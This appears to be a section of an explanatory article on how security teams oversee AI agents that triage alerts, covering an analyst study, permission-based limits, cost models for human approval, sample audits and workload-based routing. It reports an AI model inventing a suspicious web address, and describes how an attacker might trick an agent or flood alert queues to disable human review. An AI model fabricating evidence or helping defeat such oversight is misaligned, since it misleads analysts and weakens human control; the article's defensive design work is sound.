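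These are the opinions of people who volunteered to talk about language models, and some were interviewed nearly two years ago. Not everyone objected to automatic decisions. One analyst argued that delay is riskier than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

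Banstola and colleagues compared their assistant's drafts with the reports that six of the university SOC's more experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept at least part of the draft's text on 91% of the tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets.

The analysts changed some of the assistant's verdicts, nearly always to harmless. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 tickets it had called uncertain and 7 of the 30 it had called malicious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its harmless verdicts. Nobody independently checked the answers, so the analysts may have been right every time. But the pattern also matches Microsoft's trial, where analysts questioned the agent's alarms much more than its all-clears.

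The analysts became willing to use the assistant only after it began attaching screenshots of the records it had looked up. A screenshot is good evidence that a lookup took place and returned a particular result, but it can't show that the assistant missed a lookup it should have made. In one case the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. By the end of the study, one analyst no longer worked on tickets without the assistant, which is how the loss of practice Bainbridge described might begin.

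### Dividing authority by consequence

One popular proposal lets the machine handle actions that do little damage and are easy to undo, and keeps people in charge of the rest. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the IT company Dariel, describes it in an IT-Online article. He would let an AI agent gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. Actions that are harder to reverse, affect more machines or change people's access would need approval, and the agent would be forbidden to take some actions. The organisation's leaders would decide which processes must not be interrupted, and where they can accept that perhaps 1–2% of automatic actions will be wrong.

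Slankamenac would enforce these limits through the agent's permissions. An instruction not to disable important accounts will probably work, but an agent without permission to disable them cannot do so even if an attacker tricks it. A supervisor therefore does not have to notice the trick in time.

The proposal assumes that the person who approves the dangerous actions judges them well. A comparison between isolating an employee's laptop and shutting down a hospital's medication server shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a program suspects malware on each machine. The earlier comparison between blocking at once and waiting assumed a person who always decides correctly, so it has to be extended to allow for mistakes. With q again the chance that the alert is real and W the harm from a wrong action, acting automatically has an expected cost of

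(1 − q) × W

Waiting for approval costs

q × (H + r × L) + (1 − q) × a × W

where H is again the damage during the wait, r the share of correct actions that the approver refuses, L the further damage after such a refusal, and a the share of wrong actions that the approver allows. The table uses invented costs and a q of 50%. The careless approver has the error rates of the aware analysts in Microsoft's trial, refusing 12% of correct actions and allowing 54% of wrong ones.

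| | Laptop | Hospital server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from a wrong action (W) | £200 | £1,000,000 |
| Damage during the wait (H) | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| Further damage after a wrong refusal (L) | £50,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of acting automatically | £100 | £500,000 |
| Expected cost with a perfect approver | £2,500 | £25,000 |
| Expected cost with a careless approver | £5,554 | £355,000 |

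For the laptop, automatic action is clearly better than even a perfect approver, because an hour without a laptop costs so little. For the server, approval is better with either approver, but the careless one provides less than a third of the perfect one's benefit. A hospital that only adds an approval button may assume it faces the perfect approver's cost of £25,000 when it faces the careless one's cost of £355,000.

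Whether a person should approve an automated action depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the consequences. If the alert about the server were 95% likely to be real, an automatic shutdown would have an expected cost of £50,000. The careless approver would raise that to £188,500, mostly by refusing shutdowns that were needed. With a perfect approver, the expected cost would be £47,500, slightly less than with an automatic shutdown.

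The error rates come from people judging emails, and someone deciding about a hospital server would presumably take more care and call the ward. Money is also a crude measure of harm to patients. Staff can restart a server in minutes, but they can't undo the harm from a missed dose, so an action should count as reversible only if both the action and its effects can be undone.

The hospital also has better options than leaving the server alone or shutting it down. The program could block the server's internet connections, or suspend the one account that looks stolen, while the ward keeps its access to the records and a person investigates. Designers can often break a dangerous action into smaller steps like these, some of which are safe enough to automate.

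Isolating one laptop does little harm, but a faulty rule might isolate 5,000 in a minute. Limiting the program to, say, ten isolations an hour without human approval would contain such a fault, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that was spreading quickly.

### Checking a sample

If people cannot usefully check every decision, they can still check a sample. This keeps analysts in practice and gives the organisation an estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Microsoft's trial suggests that reviewers should judge each sampled case before they see the machine's decision.

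A reviewer who checks a random sample is much more likely to find common errors than rare ones. In the example with 500 emails, 20 of the 400 that the agent cleared were attacks. A reviewer who read 60 of the cleared emails and recognised 83% of the attacks among them would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only one cleared alert in 1,000 were an attack, the same reviewer would have a 5% chance after reading 60 alerts and would need to read about 3,600 for a 95% chance. Planting test attacks takes less work and can also measure how often the machine misses rare attacks, but it covers only the kinds that somebody has thought to plant.

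### Routing by the operator's workload

Most designs that send selected decisions to a person choose them by how risky the case is or how unsure the model is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) objects that this treats the reviewer as equally capable at all times. Its example is a submarine sailor who operates the combat system and also watches a security display covering nearly a thousand machines. An alert the sailor could investigate on a quiet day may go unread while the submarine steers through crowded water.

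They propose to estimate the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as a high load. The system would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to attack, mainly from whether its communications are active. It would then choose one of four treatments for each alert:

1. Handle the alert automatically and keep a record.
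2. Show the sailor the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning.
3. Ask the sailor to review all of the reasoning.
4. Send the case to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The system designed by Conklin and colleagues would interrupt the sailor less readily with minor alerts when workload is high, and escalate more readily when exposure is high. They recognise that handling more alerts automatically could make the sailor complacent, so the system keeps every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly forces the sailor to review a sample.

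Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that data about the surroundings can predict when people review alerts badly. Nobody has tested it, and the thresholds are also provisional.

The idea would be harder to apply in an ordinary SOC, where the obvious sign of a heavy workload is a long queue of alerts, which an attacker can lengthen. If the system responded by hiding more alerts from the analysts, an attacker could switch off human review by flooding the queue with false alarms. Conklin and colleagues exclude the volume of non-security alerts from their workload estimate, partly because an attacker might influence such signals, but elsewhere they list alert volume among the data that the system would use. A SOC could rely on signals that outsiders cannot easily change, such as how many analysts are on duty and how long they have been working.
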